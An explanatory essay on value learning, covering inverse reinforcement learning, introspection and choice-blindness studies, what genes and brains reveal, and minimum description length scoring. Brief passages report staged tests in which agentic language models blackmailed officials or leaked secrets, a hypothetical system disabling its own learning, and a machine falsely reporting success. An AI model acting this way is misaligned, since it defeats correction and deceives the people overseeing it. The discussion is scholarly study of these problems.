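# Learning human values from behaviour by finding the simplest rules that explain it

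## The problem of teaching a machine values that nobody can write down

Value learning is the attempt to build a machine that infers what people care about from evidence, such as their choices or judgements, instead of receiving a finished list of goals from its programmers. It is part of AI alignment, the field that studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Value learning is needed because evolution and learning built the mechanisms behind human choices, but neither produced a description of them. People can say a good deal about what they want, but nobody has written a statement complete enough for a machine that would follow it literally. One proposal is to have a machine infer the missing description by observing what people do and looking for the simplest set of rules that explains it.

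### Basic terms

A person's *values* are what she wants or cares about. A commuter who drives home every evening, for example, might want to get there soon and to stay off the steep road in winter. Her values are distinct from the mistakes she makes in pursuing them. She sometimes misses her exit when she is tired, but that doesn't mean she likes the longer route.

A *policy* is a full account of what an agent does in every situation. Hers covers each junction in every kind of weather and traffic, including junctions she has never reached, and the missed exits are part of it. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state and action a number for how much the agent wants it, and it is the usual formal stand-in for values. Hers might subtract one point for each minute on the road and twenty for the steep road in snow. A standard formula, which Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete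 Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, use in their survey of ways to infer preferences from choices, connects the two. The value of following policy π from state s is

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\, r_0 + \beta r_1 + \beta^2 r_2 + \cdots \,\right]$$

Here r₀ is the reward for the agent's first action, taken in state s, r₁ is the reward for its second action, taken in the next state, and so on. β is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and E is the average over the possible outcomes when the agent follows π. A perfectly rational agent follows the policy with the highest value, but the commuter does not, because she misses exits.

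*Induction* means inferring a general rule from cases. A passenger who has seen the driver take the river road on twenty rainy evenings concludes that she takes it when it rains. A *prior* is the weight a learner gives each hypothesis before seeing data. Before the first trip, the passenger already thinks "she avoids traffic" is more likely than "she avoids streets whose names begin with M", and it would take many odd detours to reverse that ranking.

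*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) means inferring an agent's reward function from its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a known reward function, such as one point for a win at chess, and learns behaviour that scores well.

Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defined the task for "observed, optimal behavior", but real people do not behave optimally. The method still works at scale where the considerations are few and familiar, as in choosing a route, though that involves only a small part of what people care about. In the largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of, engineers for Google Maps fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

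### Soares's statement of the problem

The hope of teaching machines ethics through examples is decades old. *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics* (Muehlhauser and Helm, 2012) quotes a 1982 passage in which I. J. Good imagined giving a machine many examples of behaviour that people call ethical, along with discussions of ethics, from which it would formulate general theories.

The usual modern statement of the problem is *The Value Learning Problem*, a technical report by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which MIRI announced in January 2015 (*New report*, 2015). Soares (2015) begins with a superintelligent system given the task of curing cancer. The goal does not rule out stealing resources, spreading robotic laboratories across the biosphere or kidnapping test subjects. The programmers meant to rule out all of these actions but did not write that down.

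Soares compares the problem to recognising cats. Writing a formal rule by hand that picks out a cat in a video is "difficult if not impossible", yet programmers can build a system that learns to do it from labelled pictures. Soares suggests specifying values in the same indirect way, by having a system learn to rate outcomes from labelled examples. He acknowledges that the comparison is loose, since a value learner would have to sort outcomes rather than images, and it is not obvious what a data set of outcomes would contain.

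Anyone can label a picture of a cat, but people may find it harder to label what they value. Soares asks how a system could learn to act as its operators intend when they have poor introspective access to their goals and to the criteria by which they judge. In one approach he discusses, the system models an operator and predicts what that person would decide with more knowledge or after hearing more moral arguments. He warns that a powerful search for arguments that win people over may find some that are invalid but extremely persuasive, and that showing one to the operator to ask whether it is valid may make the answer unreliable.

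*Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still uses Soares's name for the problem, and separates identifying which values are relevant to a decision from estimating how people rank them.

### The argument for induction, step by step

The case for learning values from examples goes like this:

1. Goals that programmers write by hand leave out things people care about.
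2. People cannot list everything that such goals omit.
3. A machine therefore has to learn its goals from examples of what people do or judge.
4. Any set of examples fits many different rules.
5. The learner therefore needs some ground for preferring one fitting rule to another, and simplicity is the usual candidate.

Soares illustrates the omissions with a proposal that Bill Hibbard made in 2001 and later acknowledged to be flawed. Hibbard suggested training a simple system to recognise happiness from faces, voices and body language, then having an intelligent system produce as much recognised happiness as it could. A world full of cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser would score highest. The goal depends only on the number of happy-looking figures, not on their size or moral worth, so a strong optimiser pushes both to whatever extreme raises that number. Adding rules does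 not help much. If the rules require real humans, the best plan left may be to drug them, and if they also forbid drugs, to manipulate the pleasure centres of people's brains.

Arbital's *Complexity of value*, an article on a wiki about alignment, reproduces the philosopher William Frankena's list of things that many cultures value for their own sake. The list includes life, health, knowledge, adventure, fair distribution and a good reputation, and the items do not seem to reduce to one another. An imagined dialogue in the article shows why nobody can simply extend the list until it is complete, because a missing value is easy to notice only once someone proposes an outcome without it. Programmers ask for worthwhile happiness, and the machine offers a universe of tiny learning programs receiving high rewards. When they object, it offers a brain with a wire in its pleasure centre, and then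 a person in a simulated world, at which point they find that they also want human relationships to be real.

The computer scientist Marvin Minsky wrote in 1984 that "our goals themselves are ambiguous", even though people tell themselves that they know what they want and merely cannot express it (quoted by Muehlhauser and Helm). *We Don’t Know Our Own Values, but Reward Bridges The Is-Ought Gap* gives the example of someone considering escamoles, a dish of ant larvae. The person feels disgust, then hears that escamoles are healthy, then decides on reflection that the disgust may be only an automatic aversion to insects. Each time, the person revises their estimate of how much escamoles are worth to them. If people find out their own values in this way, they have no complete list of values to write down, and psychological experiments on introspection give further reason to doubt that such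 a list exists.

A commenter on the Arbital article argued that the complexity of human values matters less than it seems. Even if everyone were certain they wanted only diamonds, nobody would be ready to commit irrevocably to one written specification of "diamond", so machines would have to learn values however simple those values were. The reply was that complexity still causes problems in modest tasks, such as getting a machine to paint all the cars pink without filling galaxies with pink cars.

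Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) raises a more practical doubt. It sets out in prose the values that the company wants its Claude models to have, and generally favours cultivating judgement over imposing strict rules. So people can write values down, at least roughly. But such a document is useful only to a reader that already understands phrases like "genuine care", and a language model learns what they mean by induction from a vast body of human writing, mostly before it is given the document.

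The inference from "nobody can write it" to "a machine must learn it from examples" is more contested, partly because it is unclear what the machine should learn. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) argues that preferences do not adequately represent human values, and proposes that AI systems follow normative standards suited to their social roles, such as general-purpose assistant. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) objects that a preference ordering contains no information about why someone holds it. A system that learns from a user's scrolling will conclude that the user wants to scroll, without recording that the user's friendships are deteriorating. Both papers object to learning the wrong thing from behaviour, but neither objection rules out induction, since a machine would have to learn role norms from somewhere too.

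Yudkowsky (2017), in *Meta-rules for (narrow) value learning are still unsolved*, argues that a rule for extracting values from observations of people could be far simpler than the values themselves, because human brains already contain the detail. He adds that nobody has proposed such a rule, even as satisfactory pseudocode. A commenter on Rohin Shah's *What is ambitious value learning?* (2018) doubted that the rule would be simple, because someone has to specify what counts as the human, what to do when the human is inconsistent, and how to infer goals from actions that fit many goals. Shah largely agreed.

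Many rules can fit the same examples. If the reward in the formula above is zero for every state and action, every policy has value zero and is therefore optimal, so this blank reward function fits the commuter's driving and any other behaviour. For this reason, *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), a robotics text, calls IRL "inherently ill-posed". Richer reward functions can also fit the same behaviour. Twenty trips along the river road are consistent with a love of the view, a dislike of traffic lights or plain habit. People's beliefs add to the ambiguity. In an example of Soares's, an operator asks a machine to take a friend to safety. The machine abandons the friend, reports success and spends the savings on the operator, who is delighted. A learner that judged only by the operator's contentment would rate this outcome above actually saving the friend.

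So the learner needs a prior, and the obvious choice is a preference for simple rules, which works well in science. But Arbital's article argues that values, unlike factual reasoning, have no simple core. The core of factual reasoning is roughly "prefer simpler hypotheses" and "prefer hypotheses that match the evidence", and a mind that learns it on small questions can go on to general relativity. This does not quite defeat the proposal, because the simplest rule that fits the data could still be very long. The harder problem is that the data may never rule out shorter, wrong rules. Soares observes that if the learner is given examples of happy people with high ratings and suffering people with low ones, the simplest generalisation may again be that human-shaped things proclaiming happiness are valuable, which would include animatronics. Most people would not think to put a puppet with a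 low rating in the training set. The preference for simplicity is therefore the most disputed part of the argument, but a learner without it would need some other prior.

### Knowing what people value and acting on it

People discussing value learning often conflate getting a machine to know what people value with getting it to act on that knowledge. Soares separates the two with an example from biology. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not conclude that contraceptives are abhorrent. They understand the process that made them but do not feel compelled to serve it. A machine could likewise understand what its makers value without acting on it.

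*Motivated Value Selection* (Armstrong, 2015) points out a difficulty specific to the second problem. Learning values differs from learning facts because the agent already has values while it learns new ones, and these affect how willing it is to learn and how likely it is to manipulate the process. For example, Soares's half-trained system rates the animatronics highly and predicts that more training data would lower that rating, so it has a reason to disable its own learning.

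Good answers about values do not guarantee good conduct in current models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which language models acted as agents under conflicting goals, for instance when the company they worked for changed direction. In some cases models from every developer blackmailed officials or leaked confidential material to competitors, although the same models score well on ordinary tests of moral judgement. These situations were staged, and the wider evidence is mixed. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) cites some studies that find persistent gaps between what models say and what they do, and others in which stated values predict behaviour in particular settings.

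People disagree about how far language models have already solved the problem of knowing human values because they mean different things by "knowing". Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) accepts that understanding values is different from caring about them, and describes a third possibility between the two, an explicit function that people can consult to learn how good an outcome is. Barnett argued that OpenAI's GPT-4 was well on the way to providing such a function, with judgement close to an average person's. Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what humans approve of, and that getting something into a machine's predictions is much easier than getting it into its preferences. Another critic compared Barnett's function to a program that dials a random number and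 asks whoever answers what is good.

The telephone joke is a fair reply to anyone who thinks alignment is entirely solved. It works less well against Barnett's narrower claim, because a stranger's answers are evidence about what people value. The weak point of that claim is its standard, "about as good as humans". In Shah's essay, ambitious value learning aims for a utility function, a scoring of outcomes much like a reward function, that would let a machine do better for people than they could do for themselves. A copy of ordinary human judgement would fall short of that aim because it would include people's errors, so the learner has to distinguish what people want from the mistakes they make.

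Yudkowsky and Soares now think most of the difficulty lies in making a machine care about human values. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they call the attempt to identify and weigh every human desire "ridiculously doomed", but accept that people could one day, in principle, point a machine at human preferences indirectly. Making the machine care about those preferences seems to them a pipe dream with present methods. Inducing rules from behaviour addresses only how a machine could learn what people value, and even complete success would not make the machine care about it.

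The first question the inductive proposal raises is what we can learn directly from people's reports, genes and brains about how they decide. The next questions are how to measure the length of a set of rules and how much behaviour a learner would need to observe. The central difficulty is whether the shortest explanation of behaviour identifies anyone's values at all, and, where it does not, whether different ways of scoring explanations, assumptions about human error, or evidence from stated judgements and text can help. The last question is how well the learned rules work in situations unlike the ones they came from.

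## What people, genes and brains reveal about how we decide

A machine could learn the rules people decide by just by asking, if people could state them. Otherwise, it might find the rules in the genome that built the brain, or in the brain itself. Psychologists have been testing what people can report about their choices for about fifty years. People do better than the pessimists of the 1970s expected, but they still can't give a full set of rules. Genes and brain recordings are harder to use than reports because someone first has to work out what the parts mean.

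### The reasons people give

The modern case against introspection comes from *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977), which proposed that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements and choices. On this view, people explain a choice by working out what would plausibly make someone choose that way and giving that as their reason. The explanation is correct only when the real cause happens to be a plausible one.

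In one of their experiments, 52 shoppers compared four identical pairs of nylon stockings and said which was the best quality. Shoppers preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned its position, and when the interviewers asked, virtually everyone denied that position had mattered. In another, 81 students memorised word pairs such as "ocean-moon" and later named a detergent. Across eight such cues, memorising the related word pairs doubled the frequency of the expected answers, such as "Tide", from 10% to 20%. Students who answered "Tide" explained that it was the best-known brand, or that their mothers used it.

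People also reported influences that did not exist. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally drowns her baby. Some read a version without a description of the baby's messy crib. Removing the description made no detectable difference to the emotional impact students reported, yet 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it predicted much the same effect. This is perhaps the best evidence for the theory, because the readers could consult their own reactions and still did no better than people who were guessing.

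Nisbett and Wilson acknowledged that they had mostly chosen situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so their error rates are a poor guide to how often people are wrong about ordinary decisions. They added that their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than the participants' reports. Early critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes that people supposedly cannot report, and that some of the experiments behind the theory used unsuitable statistical tests. A reanalysis of one of those experiments found clear evidence that people did have access to their reasons. The stockings experiment also measured the effect of position only across the whole group. Some shoppers who picked the right-most pair would have picked the same pair wherever it lay, and the experiment cannot show which of them were wrong to deny that position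 influenced them.

In the 1980s, the psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon defended some uses of verbal reports. They thought people could reliably say what they were thinking about while they worked on a task, but were much less reliable when explaining afterwards why they had done something, because that invites them to theorise.

### Swapped choices

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving false reasons for their choices. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand over the rejected photograph, then asked the participant to explain the choice. Participants objected at once to only 46 of 354 swaps (13%). They detected at most 26%, including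 swaps they reported only in interviews afterwards. The experimenters called this effect choice blindness.

Some of the explanations could not have been true. One person who had chosen a blonde woman said it was because of her dark hair. Others described the face they had originally chosen, for instance praising her smile while holding a photograph of a different woman who looked solemn. Independent raters found no difference in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of real choices and explanations of swapped ones.

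The trick also works on moral opinions, which are less trivial than judgements of attractiveness. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements from 1 ("completely disagree") to 9 ("completely agree"), and then to read aloud and explain three of their answers. A hidden slip of paper had reversed two of the three statements. Someone who had agreed that governments should be forbidden to monitor e-mail on a large scale now appeared to agree that they should be permitted to. Participants corrected slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% of participants accepted at least one. They often argued coherently for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes before. Participants accepted nearly a third of the reversals even when their original rating was a 1 or a 9.

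All of these figures count what people said, and people may notice a swap without mentioning it. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, tested this on a computer, with 41 people choosing between colour photographs and 23 choosing between faces. The experimenters swapped eight of each person's 30 choices. Participants reported 56% of the photograph swaps and 60% of the face swaps. Afterwards, the experimenters explained the trick and asked participants to identify the swapped pairs. By this measure, participants had noticed about 65% of the swaps they had not reported. Their pupils also widened at swapped pictures, whether or not they reported the swap, as pupils generally do when people are surprised.

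The 65% figure should be treated with caution because it comes mostly from the photographs. With faces, which are closer to the original experiment, participants later identified only 20 of the 68 swaps they had let pass, and they also picked out quite a few pairs that nobody had swapped. People who think a computer has malfunctioned may also behave differently from people who have just watched a stranger hand them a card. Grassi and colleagues have shown that the original detection rates are probably too low, but not that choice blindness is an illusion.

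Their results give less reason to trust people's explanations. In the photograph experiment, eight of the ten people who never mentioned a swap said afterwards that they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them. All ten could later identify swapped pairs, so it seems people will sometimes invent reasons for a choice they know they did not make. A machine that asked them to explain their choices would get fluent answers but learn the wrong preferences.

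### Moral judgements without reasons

Moral dumbfounding is a different failure, in which people keep a judgement after running out of reasons for it. Jonathan Haidt and two colleagues described it in 2000 in a never formally published study of University of Virginia undergraduates. *The causal cognition of wrong doing* describes the design. The students judged a story about a man who must steal to save a loved one's life, which the experimenters expected to prompt ordinary reasoning, along with stories about incest and cannibalism. They also decided whether to drink juice after the experimenter had dipped a sterilised cockroach in it, and whether to sign a paper handing over their soul after death.

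In the best-known story, a brother and sister, Julie and Mark, have sex once. The experimenters wrote the story to rule out harm. Of the 30 students in the final sample, 20% at first said the act was acceptable. An interviewer then challenged every reason the others gave, but by the end the figure had risen only to 32%, a change of about four people. Most students still condemned the act, though none of their reasons had survived the interview.

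*The curious tale of Julie and Mark* offers another explanation. In its three studies, participants tended not to believe that the siblings' act was harmless, despite being told that it was. They therefore had a reason for their judgement, but the interviewer had refused to accept it. When the researchers accounted for what participants believed about harm and what they thought could justify a moral judgement, the estimated rate of dumbfounding fell to about zero. *Just wrong?*, however, reports dumbfounding in a Chinese sample, an Indian sample and a mixed sample drawn mainly from the Middle East and North Africa, and cites earlier experiments in which beliefs about harm did not adequately explain the effect.

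It may not matter much for value learning who is right. Suppose a student says that incest is wrong because of the risk of birth defects. A machine that took this as the student's rule would conclude that Julie and Mark, who used contraception, had done nothing wrong, and the student would reject that conclusion. The student's verdict is better evidence of what they care about than the rule they gave to support it.

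### Reporting the weights behind a choice

Most of these experiments look for errors in unusual places. A value learner also needs something more ordinary, namely how much each consideration counts when someone chooses a home or a film. In 2025, Morris, Carlson and colleagues, in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured how well people can report this. Each participant made 100 choices between two options that differed on nine attributes, such as a home's size, the quality of its kitchen and the traffic nearby. The classical model of such choices gives each option *x* a score

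$$V(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \cdots + w_9 x_9$$

where *x*₁ is how the option rates on the first attribute, *w*₁ is how much the person cares about that attribute, and so on. The person picks the option with the higher score. Many people simplify this, for example by looking only at the attribute that matters most to them. Morris and colleagues considered three such shortcuts, which gave six possible methods of choosing. They worked out from each person's choices which weights and which method fitted best, and compared the results with what the person said.

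Only 40% of these participants used the full formula, though some earlier studies had assumed that everyone did. Nisbett and Wilson's theory implies that people guess at their own weights as an outside observer would. To test this, the researchers also showed some people's choices to observers and paid the observers for accurate guesses about the weights. A correlation of 1 in the table would mean that the reported weights rose and fell exactly in line with the fitted ones.

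| Choices | Average correlation, own report | Average correlation, observer's report | People who named their whole method correctly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rental homes, same set for everyone | 0.80 | about 0.63 | 35% |
| Rental homes, different set for each person | 0.86 | not tested | 36% |
| Films (participants had to watch one trailer) | 0.57 | about 0.32 | 47% |

These figures for the weights are high. About half of the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but leaving such people out lowers the three averages only to 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52. Morris and colleagues also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the result for homes. The average prediction was 0.44, and senior faculty were the most pessimistic, at 0.32. However, the experts predicted that 36% of people would correctly describe their method of choosing, which was almost exactly right.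 Random answers would have been correct about 17% of the time.

The gap between choosers and observers is hard to explain if people only theorise about themselves. It doesn't quite prove that they introspect, since choosers might remember earlier decisions or hold accurate theories about their own tastes. But in that case, people with more experience of renting homes or choosing films should have given more accurate reports, and they did not. Even sceptics of introspection can accept that the chooser knows something that a motivated observer of 100 choices does not.

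Accuracy also varied widely between individuals, from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and questionnaires about how introspective people consider themselves did not predict it. A machine therefore could not find out whose reports to trust by asking people how introspective they are. The conditions also made accurate reports easier to give. The researchers told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose, and gave them a table rating each flat on nine labelled attributes, which people choosing a real flat do not have.

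Farber (2026), a college thesis, reports a less favourable result. In it, 471 people made 27 choices between foods that varied on nine attributes, then ranked the attributes by importance. Only 12.9% gave first place to the attribute that their choices suggested mattered most, while picking at random would give about 11%. Part of the difference from Morris and colleagues may be noise, since 27 choices are few for estimating nine weights, and a person with two almost equally important attributes can easily name the "wrong" one. But people may also like to think they care about nutrition more than they do.

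The experiments suggest that people report most accurately how much they care about considerations that are in plain view and have their attention. They are mediocre at describing how they combine those considerations into a choice. They are worst at reporting influences they have no reason to suspect, such as where an object lies on a table or whether they have seen it before. People tend to like familiar things more, but rarely mention familiarity as a reason. *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind* suggests that some of these failures may come from inattention, and proposes testing whether people who practise attending to their own thinking report it more accurately. If they do, the limits psychologists have measured so far are partly due to a lack of practice.

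### What the genome can specify

One might also hope to find people's values written in their genes. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, explains why the genes would hold something else. Evolution favours organisms that leave surviving offspring and relatives, but no organism can observe its lifetime success at this and learn from it. It can learn from signals such as hunger and pain. Sotala uses a formal model in which an agent with reward function *r* lives in an environment *e* and produces a life history *h*, which has evolutionary fitness *F(h)*. The reward function that evolution favours is

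$$r^{*} = \arg\max_{r}\; \mathbb{E}_{e}\left[F(h)\right]$$

that is, the one whose owners do best on average across the environments in which the species evolved. Fitness appears in the formula, but the agent never sees it. The agent pursues whatever *r* rewards.

Sotala then proposes that human values are concepts people form during their lives by grouping situations that have brought them rewards, and that people come to value these concepts for their own sake. One piece of supporting evidence comes from a program by the AI company DeepMind that learned to play 49 Atari games. In *Space Invaders*, it learned to represent screens in similar ways when their expected scores were similar, even if the screens looked different. This is suggestive, but a program learning to play an arcade game is quite different from a person coming to value loyalty.

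The alignment researcher Alex Turner made a stronger argument in 2022. It runs roughly as follows:

1. Concepts such as "death", "my family" and "cheating on my partner" form during a person's life, probably in a cortex whose detailed connections start out more or less random.
2. The neurons that will carry a given concept, and the way they will encode it, are therefore not predictable before birth.
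3. A circuit that reacted to the thought "I am cheating" would have to be connected to those neurons.
4. Genes cannot specify such a connection in advance, so they cannot directly make people feel bad whenever they have that thought.

Turner compares this to the position of engineers who want an AI to value trees. They may be confident that the AI will learn what a tree is, but before training they can't write code that finds the concept inside the network. Sensory signals, by contrast, arrive in predictable places, so genes could connect the eye to a simple detector for cute faces and have that detector trigger a reward.

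One reply is that concepts might settle in roughly the same place in everyone, as edge detectors do in the visual cortex. Turner responds that the brains of people born blind organise themselves very differently. If caring about others depended on a circuit that required the concept of a person to be where it is in sighted people's brains, people born blind should lack an important source of concern for others. Turner thinks it more likely that no such circuit exists.

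The argument applies to biases as well as values. Turner doubts that genes specify a circuit that detects sunk costs and makes people keep investing because of them. If Turner is right, a person's values and biases both emerge from the same learning process, and the genome does not specify them separately.

Turner first estimated a less than 4% chance that the genome can detect thoughts about other people. After talking with another researcher, he estimated about an 8% chance that it has access to several interesting kinds of thought, then lowered this to 3%. In October 2024 he raised it to 30%, because researchers had found a way to train artificial networks so that chosen kinds of learning end up in chosen regions, and genes might conceivably do something similar.

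Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher who works on theories of the brain, agrees that learned concepts have no fixed location in the brain, but argues that innate circuits can steer learning without genes specifying where each concept is. He divides the brain into a large part that learns from scratch, including the cortex, and a smaller part that genes specify in detail, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem. The smaller part has its own crude senses. It might, for example, contain a circuit that triggers alarm at small scuttling shapes. Each alarm also acts as a training signal, and connections in the learning part adjust until they predict it. Whatever pattern of activity tends to come before the alarm, including the person's learned concept of a spider, will then set it off, so that eventually even the word "spider" can trigger it.

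A rat experiment that Sotala describes fits this picture. Rats normally dislike intensely salty tastes, but when they are short of salt they start to want it, even before tasting it in that condition and learning that they now enjoy it. An innate process that monitors the body's salt can evidently change the appeal of something the animal has learned about. Kindness and a sense of fairness are harder to explain this way, and Byrnes himself regards social instincts as a difficult case.

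*Human Values Are Contingent*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, offers a guess about one of them.

The essay suggests that early primates predicted one another by using their own brains to simulate other minds, and that this simulation affected their own feelings, which is why people wince when someone else drops a rock on a toe. It also stresses that culture shaped the values that developed from such reactions. The movement against slavery, for instance, drew on a Christian belief that all people are equal before God. If so, someone who understood the genome perfectly would still need to know a person's upbringing and a good deal of history to work out what that person values.

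### What brain recordings show

An adult's brain does contain the results of all this learning, and neuroscientists can already read some signals related to value. In *Neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex encode economic value* (2006), Padoa-Schioppa and Assad offered monkeys a choice between different amounts of two juices. Some neurons just behind the forehead fired in proportion to the value of the juice the monkey chose, whichever juice it was and wherever it appeared on the screen. In *Decoding subjective decisions from orbitofrontal cortex* (2016), Rich and Wallis found that as monkeys deliberated, the recorded activity switched back and forth between patterns for the two options. The monkeys decided faster when the pattern for the option they chose was strong. Brain scans of people are much coarser, but in *Orbitofrontal cortex encodes willingness to pay in everyday economic transactions*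 (2007), Plassmann, O'Doherty and Rangel found that activity in a similar region rose with the amount hungry volunteers bid for snacks.

In each case the researchers needed behaviour to interpret the signal. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad first worked out from the monkeys' choices how much of one juice was worth a given amount of the other. They could not have identified the neurons that tracked value from firing rates alone. In the snack study, researchers likewise needed the bids to interpret the brain signal.

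Brains also contain more than one signal that could be interpreted as value. Sotala cites evidence that wanting something and liking it depend on different neural processes, and that drugs or other interventions can suppress one without the other. An addict may crave a drug that no longer gives much pleasure. Sotala suggests that a value learner should give more weight to liking, because wanting without liking resembles a compulsion. He calls this a preliminary conjecture, and it rests on an intuition about what matters to people that measuring the two processes could not provide.

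Choosing the pleasure signal creates its own problems. Muehlhauser and Helm describe research suggesting that sensations are not pleasant in themselves, and that small "hedonic hotspots" in the brain add a gloss of pleasure to them. A machine that defined value as this gloss would have identified the signal correctly, but it could still end up manipulating people's brains, as with Hibbard's happiness recogniser.

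A complete map of the brain's connections would not settle the question either. Biologists published a wiring diagram of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986, and one of an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000, in 2024. These maps help predict which neurons will respond to a taste or a touch, but they don't label any connection as a desire or a bad habit. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), Jonas and Kording showed how misleading a full map can be. They applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulated 1970s chip running three video games, including *Donkey Kong*. When they disabled transistors one at a time, they found some whose loss stopped only one game. A neuroscientist might have called those needed only for *Donkey Kong* the "*Donkey Kong* transistors", but they performed simple operations that weren't specific to the game.

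If researchers could simulate the commuter's entire brain, they could find out her policy, meaning what she would do at every junction. But the simulation would miss her exit when tired, as she does, and the researchers would still have to decide whether that was a preference or a mistake. Some philosophers and alignment researchers think the structure of the brain's algorithm could help them decide, but that structure would need interpreting too.

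### What is left for induction, and what reports add

Induction from behaviour therefore has to do several things that none of these routes does alone. It has to find the influences that people don't suspect and the shortcuts by which they combine the considerations they do know about, estimate weights where nobody has listed the attributes in advance, and connect signals in the brain to the things they are about. Even the studies that support self-report depend on induction, since Morris and colleagues compared people's stated weights with weights inferred from choices. If the models used to infer those weights were wrong, some of the apparent errors in people's reports could be errors in the models.

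But people's reports are still good evidence for a learner. The paid observers in that experiment saw all 100 choices, much as a machine that watches behaviour would. Yet for homes, the choosers' own reports accounted for about twice as much of the variation in the fitted weights as the observers' reports did, and for films, five times as much. A learner could use such reports as its prior, starting from the weights a person states and revising them as choices come in. It should trust the stated weights more than the stated method, and both more than a reason given after the fact for a single choice.

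People's reports can also reveal mistakes that their choices alone may not. In Grassi and colleagues' photograph experiment, some participants reported some swaps but kept quiet about others. Of the 13 who explained their silence, 11 said they had thought they pressed the wrong key. A machine relying only on the picture shown and the lack of objection would have recorded a preference for that picture, but the participants could have told it that they had wanted the other one.

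## Scoring a set of rules by its length

People's reports are good evidence, but they don't provide a full set of rules. A learner that also watches behaviour will find many rules that fit what it has seen, so it needs a numerical measure of simplicity to choose the simplest. The usual measure is the number of bits needed to write a rule down plus the number needed to list the cases where the rule is wrong.

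### The two-part code

The information theorist Jorma Rissanen introduced the minimum description length (MDL) principle in 1978. It tells a learner to choose the hypothesis for which the hypothesis plus the data encoded with its help is shortest. In the earliest and simplest version, described by Grünwald, in *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle*, the learner picks the hypothesis *H* that minimises

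$$L(H) + L(D \mid H)$$

*L(H)* is the number of bits it takes to describe the hypothesis *H*, and *L(D|H)* is the number it takes to describe the data *D* to someone who already has the hypothesis. One bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question. A crude rule has a small *L(H)* and a large *L(D|H)*, while a rule that covers every detail has a large *L(H)* and a small *L(D|H)*.

*Inferring Decision Trees Using the Minimum Description Length Principle* (Quinlan and Rivest, 1989) explains the idea with a sender and a receiver. Both have a table of the weather on 14 Saturday mornings, but only the sender's copy has the last column, which records whether each morning suited some unspecified activity. The sender wants to supply that column in as few bits as possible, and can either spell it out, at one bit per morning, or state a rule about the weather and then list the exceptions. The aim is to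 classify new mornings correctly, and the message is only a device for defining the best rule.

Suppose there are *n* cases and the rule is wrong about *k* of them. The sender first transmits *k*, which could be any whole number from 0 to *n*, so this takes log₂(*n* + 1) bits. The receiver then knows that the exceptions are one of the possible sets of *k* cases out of *n*, and has to learn which. The total cost of the exceptions is

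$$\log_2(n+1) + \log_2\binom{n}{k}$$

Quinlan and Rivest also sketch a derivation by Rissanen that connects this formula to prediction. The sender goes through the cases in order. After *t* cases with *s* exceptions, the sender and receiver both estimate the probability that the next case is an exception as (*s* + 1)/(*t* + 2). An outcome with probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, and these lengths add up to exactly the total the formula gives. A rule whose exceptions take few bits to encode would therefore have predicted the data well.

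The method saves bits only when exceptions are rare. Nine of the 14 mornings were suitable, and sending them as exceptions to "no morning is suitable" takes 14.9 bits, slightly more than sending the column itself.

### Two hundred promises

Suppose a learner has watched someone decide 200 times whether to keep a promise, and knows the circumstances each time. Without a rule, recording the 200 decisions takes 200 bits. If rules are written with a vocabulary of 1,024 equally likely words, each word takes 10 bits and the rule "keep promises" takes 20. The person broke 30 promises, and listing those exceptions takes about 126 bits, so the rule and its exceptions together take about 146.

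In 24 of the 30 cases, keeping the promise would have hurt someone, so "Keep promises unless someone would be hurt" leaves only 6 exceptions, which take about 44 bits to encode. If the extra clause takes 25 bits, the rule takes 45 and the total falls to about 89. The learner could remove the last 6 exceptions by adding a clause for each, such as "except on the day of the storm". At 15 bits a clause, the rule would grow to 135 bits, and encoding the fact that no exceptions remain would take about 8 more. The rule would then fit every case, but the total would rise to about 143 bits.

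| Choices | Rule | Exceptions | Bits for the rule | Bits for the data | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | None | – | 0 | 200 | 200 |
| 200 | Keep promises | 30 | 20 | 126 | 146 |
| 200 | Keep promises unless someone would be hurt | 6 | 45 | 44 | 89 |
| 200 | The same, plus a clause for each exception | 0 | 135 | 8 | 143 |
| 20 | None | – | 0 | 20 | 20 |
| 20 | Keep promises | 3 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
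| 20 | Keep promises unless someone would be hurt | 1 | 45 | 9 | 54 |

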